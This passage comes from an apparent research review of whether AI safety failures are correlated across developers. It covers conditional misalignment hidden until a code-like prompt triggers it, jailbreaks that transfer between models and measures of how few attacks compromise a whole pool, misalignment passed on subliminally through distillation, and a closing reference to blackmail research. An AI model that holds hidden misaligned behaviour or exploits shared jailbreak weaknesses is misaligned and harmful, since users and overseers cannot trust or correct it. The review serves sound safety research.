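Ordinary training may not easily remove misalignment, which counts against the standard techniques. Although OpenAI reported that a small amount of further fine-tuning on good data, even unrelated data, could reverse the problem, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such repairs may only hide it. In that study, GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test questions,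 but 22% of the time when told to format its answers like a piece of code. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

It is less certain how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) detected it in only 6 of 23 tests after a statistical correction, although it was more severe in larger models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it more fragile than earlier work suggested. In those experiments, the apparent ability of a few good examples to cure a model almost at once was largely an effect of answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The condition may therefore be rarer than the table suggests, but the standard techniques still don't reliably prevent it.

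The "no" for representation engineering has better support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced the behaviour to internal patterns associated with particular characters, or personas. OpenAI found that these patterns also distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and proposed using them as an early warning. A check that runs while people use the model might detect a hidden persona when a prompt triggers it, which a test before release could miss.

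Developers can also intervene in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the training text, which lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Dung and Mai's table does not include this technique, which acts earlier than any of the standard techniques listed there.

### A formal argument for Scientist AI

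*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed safety argument for Scientist AI. The proposed system would treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and then estimate whether the claim is true. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The system could therefore predict how a manipulative person would behave without any incentive to manipulate.

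The argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors. Suppose that, among all possible predictors that do equally well in training, at most a share R would be dangerous, and that training could multiply this share by at most C. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if one in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both R and C should be small, but they have not measured either.

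This supports the "no" under early deception more clearly but doesn't settle it. The "unclear" under collusion stands, because the proof covers only a single predictor, not several interacting. The proof also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor, which were among the reasons for doubt about capability. The safety tax remains unknown because there is no finished algorithm yet for turning ordinary text into the required form.

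Some indirect evidence suggests that treating text as evidence helps. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful answers into a model's prompt, either as demonstrations of how to reply or as documents. Of the model's scored answers to other questions, 32–34% were misaligned with the demonstrations and about 1% with the documents. However, these were only examples in a prompt, and Scientist AI would have to maintain the same distinction throughout its training.

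### Choosing a second technique

A developer that already uses RLHF can use the table to see which failure modes would remain uncovered if it added another technique. The safety tax does not belong in this comparison, because adding a second technique increases it.

| Added to RLHF | Failure modes that would still defeat every technique in use |
|---|---|
| RLAIF or weak-to-strong | capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation |
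| Debate | capability, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation |
| Representation engineering | early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Debate and representation engineering | dangerous generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | dangerous generalisation (and early deception, according to the text) |
| Scientist AI | none for certain (capability, according to the text) |

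Representation engineering looks like the best next step for most companies. It is cheap, works with existing models and covers three of RLHF's five failure modes, although only its coverage of emergent misalignment has much experimental support. RLAIF may improve a model in other ways, but it adds almost nothing as a backup for RLHF. Debate is worth adding mainly because it might protect against deception, and that possible protection is also what most needs testing. Scientist AI would share the fewest failure modes with RLHF, but it is still a research project, and Dung and Mai think publicly funded programmes are better placed than companies to pay for it.

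Similarly, if one company relies on human feedback and another on AI feedback, they use different techniques but are exposed to the same five conditions. They would be less likely to fail together if one of them used a technique that did not depend on a supervisor's judgement. If both added representation engineering, each would probably be safer, but early deception could still cause both to fail.

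## Experiments on whether separately built systems err separately

Dung and Mai reasoned about which techniques would fail together. Researchers can also measure this by running several systems, built by different people for the same task, on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. Software engineers did so in the 1980s to test N-version programming, a method some of them hoped would make critical software safer. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If the programs fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong on the same input.

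### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program checked a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

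Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if they failed independently. The calculation gave about 126 coincident failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

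Programs from different universities also failed together, so the overlap did not come from students at one university learning the same habits. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but these coincided 325 times.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not just when it is 0. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes.

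### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics, which comes from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two separately built systems fail on an input x. The chance that both fail on a random input is then

E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The first part is the product of the two average failure rates, which is how often both systems would fail together if their failures were independent. The second part, the covariance, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

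Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both programs fail on 0.01% of them. Now suppose 95% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while each program has a 20% chance of failing on the remaining 5%. Each still fails on 1% of inputs overall, but both fail on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Joint failure is 20 times as likely, although neither team copied from the other.

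Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than common misunderstandings, which would leave a disproportionate share of shared faults in finished software. Similarly, if every AI developer tests its models thoroughly before release, the tests may remove most of the faults peculiar to one model and leave the ones that nobody thought to look for.

The covariance can also be negative. If the 5% of inputs that were hard for one program were easy for the other, the two would never fail together. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Choosing methods for their different weaknesses, as Dung and Mai try to do, is therefore more promising than having separate teams work on the same problem in the hope that they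 differ. Knight and Leveson similarly pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

### Can correlated versions still beat a single one?

N-version programming can be worth doing even if the versions don't fail independently. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several diverse versions are significantly more reliable than one good version, and are cost-effective in the long run where failures are expensive.

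In Knight and Leveson's published counts, the average program failed 702 times in a million tests. If three of the 27 programs are chosen at random and the group fails only when at least two of them do, the average falls to about 37. Majority voting therefore removes about 95% of the failures, but leaves more than 30 times as many as the roughly 1 expected if the programs failed independently.

A team that can afford three programs could instead spend the money on improving one. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and voting cannot improve on that. But the acceptance tests could not have identified those six, because all 27 programs passed. The advantage of voting may shrink as programs improve, if shared faults are the last to be fixed.

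### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

The expense of hiring several teams of programmers limited the use of N-version programming, but AI systems can now write many versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the same kind of 200-case test on a million random inputs.

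Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap, because most of the expected coincidences come from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 coincident failures among them, compared with fewer than three expected.

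Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large when the points are nearly in a line. They made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

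Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of that reduction came from outvoting the one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Voting protects well against mistakes that few programs make, but when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, they outvoted the one that was right, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

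A broader experiment found a smaller benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs was correct 91% of the time. The gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed.

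Mixing models helped most. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the possible improvement, while five programs from the same model achieved only 24%. Mixing programming languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. The strongest single model was correct 98% of the time and no combination of models beat it, so a developer would have done better to use that model alone.

Programs that fail in different ways can also share an underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake: they used the overall dimensions of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a favourable case for independence, because the instructions are precise and there is one correct behaviour. However, they selected problems of middling difficulty and did not test the largest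 models.

### Measuring whether models share wrong answers

Most other evidence about language models comes from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

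Kim and colleagues look only at shared errors because overall agreement is misleading. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with this by subtracting the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would have:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

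Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both should be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They should choose the same wrong option on about a third of those 4, which brings their expected agreement to about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80 questions, the corrected figure is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

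Two weaker models that each get 50 questions right have an expected agreement of about 33%, so if they agree on 60 questions, the corrected figure is 0.40. The weaker pair agree much less often, but their mistakes are almost as closely related. The full measure used by Goel and colleagues also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

Without such a correction, a correlation can look more alarming than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw.

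The correction in the example doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the behaviour of other models. They had each of 38 models answer every question in ten benchmarks five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the other 36 to calculate how often the two should make the same mistake, then applied the same kind of correction as in the example.

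Tieman and Markou then tested whether the way models write predicts which pairs will fail together. They ran the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two responses that compress well together have patterns in common, so after adjusting for which characters the responses contained, they used joint compression to measure how alike two models are. The average chance-corrected rate of shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different.

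So differences between models matter, and some can be detected without knowing how a company trained its model. But the relationship between these differences and shared mistakes is fairly weak. After adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.22, and the result was clear for only four of the ten benchmarks individually. On average, even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than the baseline predicts.

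### Different companies, similar errors

A model's developer is a poor guide to how independent its errors are. After accounting for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more often on the larger one. These are small additions to the average agreement rates of 60% and 42%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models tend to misjudge the same quantities when making rough numerical estimates, and that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

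Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that difference is legitimate, since good evaluators should agree that some applicants are unsuitable, but the result shows that a market with many models can still be far from having many independent opinions.

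Similar errors can also be a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers by 39 models were correct. One judge, a large model in the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A judge is likely to accept an error it would have made itself. A developer that uses another company's model as a safety check may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

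Adding more judges does not necessarily solve this. By a standard estimate, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions and found an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than one from a family already on the panel, but still much less than a full vote.

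Other panels gave similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5. The evidence is mixed on whether such panels are worth using. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every member, but the nine-judge panel did not meaningfully outperform its best judge.

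Differences between models can help one supervise another, as well as limit joint failure. Goel and colleagues tried weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when it and its weaker supervisor had initially made different mistakes. The relationship held, but was much weaker, after adjusting for the difference in their accuracy.

### Do more capable models fail more alike?

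If models become more alike as they improve, diversity could disappear just as their failures become more dangerous. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. After correcting for chance, models in the more accurate groups agreed more with each other. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

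Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programming. The stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker ones tended to make the same elementary mistakes. For example, one problem has a solution that runs in almost no time, but 254 programs used a slow method that failed on large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. The strongest models never made this mistake.

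The results may conflict because the tasks differ. A weak model that doesn't understand a multiple-choice question may pick almost any option, whereas a strong one may go wrong mainly where a particular wrong answer is especially plausible. In programming, weak models can all make the same mistake that strong ones avoid. Errors in the answer key could also make strong models look more alike, because every model that gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so bad answer keys do not explain most of the similarity there.

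It is therefore too early to say that models generally fail more alike as AI advances. All the models compared are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The link with instruction tuning is worth following up because developers do much of their alignment work at that stage, but the analysis was preliminary and does not show that the tuning caused the similarity.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

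Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models wrote the same phrases word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs might be responsible, but could not check because companies disclose too little about how they train their models.

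*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the figures exaggerate the effect. Two responses to the same request score about 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they contain different ideas, because they share a subject and style. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity. Pairs of responses in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In their own test with 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But this is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it.

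Simple changes to the prompt can reduce some of the uniformity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models for startling images or told them to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

More importantly, the Artificial Hivemind study is weak evidence about whether safeguards would fail together, because models that give similar answers need not make similar errors. Two models could both compare time to a river and still fail on quite different questions. Tieman and Markou found almost no difference in shared wrong answers between the pairs of models whose open-ended responses were closest in meaning and the pairs whose responses were furthest apart (0.141 and 0.139).

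### From wrong answers to alignment failures

These experiments measured wrong answers, not alignment failures. A wrong answer to a science question need not be a sign of misalignment, and a badly misaligned model could get every question right. Wrong answers also depend heavily on knowledge from pretraining, for which companies use much of the same public text. Alignment depends more on later training, which may vary more between companies than pretraining does, or less if they all copy the same procedure. Alignment failures could therefore be more or less correlated than wrong answers, and experiments on shared safety weaknesses are a better guide to that correlation.

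The benefits of voting do not carry over directly to AI models either. In N-version programming, all the programs do the same task, and the system compares their outputs before it acts. Different companies' models usually work for different users, and nobody compares their outputs. If one model acts harmfully, the others can help only if someone has set them up to check it or if they can limit the damage afterwards.

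Shared difficulty probably does apply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that aligning powerful AI turns out to be hard. If it is hard, each of five developers has an independent 50% chance of failing. If it is not, they all succeed. Each developer's overall risk is 10%, as in the earlier calculations, but the chance that all five fail is 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.6%. That is more than 600 times the figure for fully independent failures, even though the developers share no data, staff or methods. The chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 19%, because failures occur only when alignment is hard. Making the developers' methods more different would reduce the joint risk further only if what was hard for one method was easier for another.

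## Experiments on shared safety weaknesses and inherited traits

Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly through alignment training, so their refusals are a good place to look for shared alignment failures. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. If the same jailbreaks work on models from different developers, the models share a weakness, even if the companies trained them separately.

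### Jailbreaks that carry over between models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. It combined 33 known kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model.

They also measured how similarly the models represent harmless text. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, then checked how much these lists overlapped between two models. In every pair with high overlap, jailbreaks that worked well on one model tended to work on the other. Some less similar pairs shared jailbreaks too, so a low overlap does not show that two models are independent. Overlap and shared jailbreaks were more closely related among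 the larger models.

Angell and colleagues made some models more alike to test whether similarity causes models to share weaknesses. They trained each of three student models to imitate a teacher from another family on 52,000 harmless instructions. The students also trained on their own refusals so that they would keep refusing, and never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request. In one pair, the overlap score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would mean identical lists. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more effective against the teacher.

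The teacher models did not change during the experiment, so a weakening of their refusals cannot explain the result. It seems a developer's model can come to share the weaknesses of another company's model just by imitating that model's harmless outputs. Distillation within a model family hardly changed the overlap, probably because those models were already alike. The researchers recommend relying more on external filters, which a company can update without retraining the model.

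### How many attacks break a whole pool?

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many different attacks it takes to compromise a group, or pool, of models. For a given harmful request, their measure is:

systemic adversarial robustness = (fewest attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool) / (number of models in the pool)

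Suppose a pool has four models, and exactly one jailbreak works on each. If the same jailbreak works on all four, one attack compromises the whole pool and the score is 1/4. If a different jailbreak works on each model, the attacker needs four to compromise the whole pool and the score is 1. If two models share a jailbreak and the other two each have their own, the score is 3/4, but one attack can still compromise half the pool. Testing each model separately would give the same result in all three cases.

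Finding the smallest possible number of attacks is impractical for large models. The researchers instead search for an attack that works on as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. This method can overestimate the number of attacks needed. If the search never compromises enough of the pool, they give the pool the maximum score of 1.

They applied the measure to a pool of eight models from five developers and to a pool of six, made up of five Qwen models and one Llama model. They fine-tuned every model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of attacks needed to compromise every model, over 100 harmful requests, fell at each step:

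| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Neither teacher was consistently worse. DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the larger effect on the pool of eight models, and Claude's on the pool of six. The eight models also shared weaknesses from the start, since about two attacks on average were enough to compromise half of them.

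In a third pool, of ten small models, the researchers tracked robustness during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Systemic robustness, measured at 85% of the pool, fell by 15.0%, while the individual models' average robustness fell by only 5.3%. The systemic decline also became clear earlier in training.

### Shared flaws or weaker models?

These results would be expected if the students picked up the same flaws from their teacher, but they could also arise if each student became easier to break. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can erode refusals in several model families. An attacker needs fewer attacks against weaker models even if their weaknesses are unrelated.

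For example, suppose an attacker tries random attacks on two models until both have failed, and each attack has an independent 25% chance of working on each model. This takes 5.7 attacks on average. If the robustness of each model falls by 5.3%, from 75% to about 71%, the average drops to 4.9 attacks, a decline of 14.5%. The exact decline depends on the starting success rate, and the researchers searched for good attacks instead of trying random ones. Still, a pool's robustness can fall by a much larger percentage than that of its members, even if their failures don't become more correlated.

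The study did not compare these pools with one in which each model learned from a different teacher, which would have been a better test. The models in the pool of six began as base models without safety training, so they cannot show much about shared flaws in that training. The pool of eight is more informative because its models had already had instruction or reasoning training.

The study's strongest evidence comes from much simpler systems, 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained them all on one teacher's labels for 240,000 images. Compromising 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer attacks, but the individual programs became hardly any easier to attack, so weaker individual programs do not explain the drop. The shared images may have contributed as well as the shared teacher. This result and the experiment by Angell and colleagues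 make it likely that distillation produces shared weaknesses, but how much it does so in large language models is uncertain.

### Traits hidden in a teacher's outputs

A student can also pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

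1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student's responses sometimes express a love of cats. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such preferences can also appear in unrelated conversations, as when a student of an owl-loving teacher mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

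Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student had started from separately initialised models. They offered a mathematical explanation that applies under certain conditions. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, which can change behaviour unrelated to those outputs. If this explanation is right, companies that build on the same open model are much more exposed to the effect than companies that each train their own.

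Later work supports a weaker version of that conclusion. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small models and compared the students with controls whose teachers had no implanted preference. When a teacher and student from the Pythia family started from the same model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different architectures, only 14% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase among them was 2.5 points.

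The shared starting model mattered less in another form of distillation, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which open models provide but some closed models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, do not. Separate starting models may therefore give a developer some protection from inherited traits when it copies a closed competitor's text, but less when it distils from an open model.

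It is unclear how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. One student model named wolves in up to 50% of its responses when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only about 13% when the test used none, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full fine-tuning, but in a very small model.

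*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way as the harmless fondness for wolves. Screening a teacher's outputs for harmful content may not prevent this, because each output can look innocent on its own. Developers may also fail to notice the misalignment afterwards. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models usually check whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, not whether it acquired safety weaknesses.

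### What distillation leaves out

Distillation can also give models from different companies the same gap in safety training. DeepSeek taught models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families to reason like DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 of its outputs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1 itself had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but DeepSeek documented no such training for the distilled models.

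The gap was large, but it was also cheap to repair. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, fine-tuned the distilled models on just 1,000 safety examples. They wrote rules for eight kinds of harm, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned through harmful requests with the relevant rules in view, and GPT-4o selected the best responses. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses over four tests:

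| Model | Original developer's safety-trained version | Version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled version after 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. Across the five models in the study, scores on reasoning tests fell by an average of only 1.1%. This is good evidence for convergence, because a developer with little money or expertise could use the same examples to make a large improvement.

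### When copying safety goes wrong

Other researchers found smaller and less reliable gains. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on the same 1,000 examples. They averaged the rates of harmful responses on three tests with the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so a lower score is better. All seven improved, by 2 to 26 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved by less than 6 points, compared with the 48-point gain that Wang and colleagues reported on somewhat different tests. Some of the difference may be because only Lee and colleagues used LoRA.

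A second shared dataset, SafeChain, made three of the seven models worse, although DeepSeek-R1 had generated its responses too. Adopting another developer's safety data therefore does not guarantee improvement.

Training a model directly on a safer model's responses can also make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three open models on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, jailbreaks worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time, less often than on any of the three open models. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a small Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for a Qwen model. A smaller rise for a Llama model could have been due to chance.

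The researchers think o1-mini's skill at handling sensitive subjects was part of the problem. About a third of its responses discussed these subjects carefully instead of plainly refusing, and the student models may have learned to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed those examples, two of the three students became safer than before training, but all three still lost some ability in mathematics.

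Models trained with the same method also keep some of their differences. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven teacher models to train six student models to reason about safety before answering. Safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. A student's internal activity was closer to that of the model it had started from when it gave an unsafe response than when it gave a safe one. Much of the remaining weakness therefore seems to come from the student's earlier training. Developers who copy one teacher but start from different models may keep some separate flaws, while those who start from the same open model are likely to share flaws from that model as well.

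### Is the gain worth the added correlation?

None of the studies in which models copied safety behaviour measured whether the improved models also failed on more of the same requests, but the results of Wang and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Their distilled Llama model responded unsafely about 44% of the time before safety training and about 5.4% afterwards. Suppose five developers start with models that fail 44% of the time, with unrelated failures, and all reach 5.4% by using the same examples. Suppose also that their models then always fail on the same requests, which is the worst case for sharing.

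| | All five respond unsafely to a request | At least one responds unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models with weak safety training | 1.7% | 95% |
| Shared safety training, failures always together | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Even on these assumptions, the chance of joint failure only triples, while the chance that at least one model responds unsafely falls from near certainty to about one in twenty. The true increase in joint failure would probably be smaller, because the models would have shared some weaknesses beforehand and would keep some separate ones afterwards.

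Developers whose models are already safe, by contrast, have much more reason to keep their methods different. As in the earlier calculations for five developers, separate models that rarely fail almost never all fail together, so a slightly better shared method would help each developer little and could make joint failure far more likely. Copying therefore benefits developers with weak safety training the most and adds the least risk for them.

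This comparison covers only refusals of harmful requests. A model that refuses reliably could still pursue a hidden goal or behave badly when acting on its own, and nobody knows whether those failures would follow the same pattern. Most of the experiments also briefly fine-tuned open models far smaller than the leading systems. Large companies train their models for longer and add filters and monitors, which could hide a shared weakness or stop it from causing harm.

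Developers may also be able to share a training procedure without sharing the responses it produces. In the method that Lee and colleagues propose, a model receives a harmful request with a note that identifies it as harmful and instructs the model to refuse. The model writes its own reasoning and refusal, a separate safety model discards unsafe responses, and the original model trains on the rest without the note. This method gave the best safety score for six of the seven models and improved the largest Qwen model's score from 19.6 to 4.5. By contrast, when two similar-sized models from different families trained on each other's safety responses, both lost reasoning ability, one of them by 22.6 percentage points.

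The method works only if a model can already recognise harm. All the models in the experiment also relied on the same safety filter, Llama Guard, so a blind spot in that filter could affect every one of them. Developers could avoid this by using the same procedure with different filters. Lee and colleagues did not test whether models that write their own safety data share fewer jailbreaks, but researchers could do so using the measure that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed.

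## How alike developers' alignment practice is

The value of copying also depends on how alike developers already are. Leading AI companies train their models in broadly the same way and use many of the same safeguards, but they differ greatly in how much care they take. Their public documents describe the broad design of their methods better than the details of procedure, and those details mattered a lot in Anthropic's work on blackmail.

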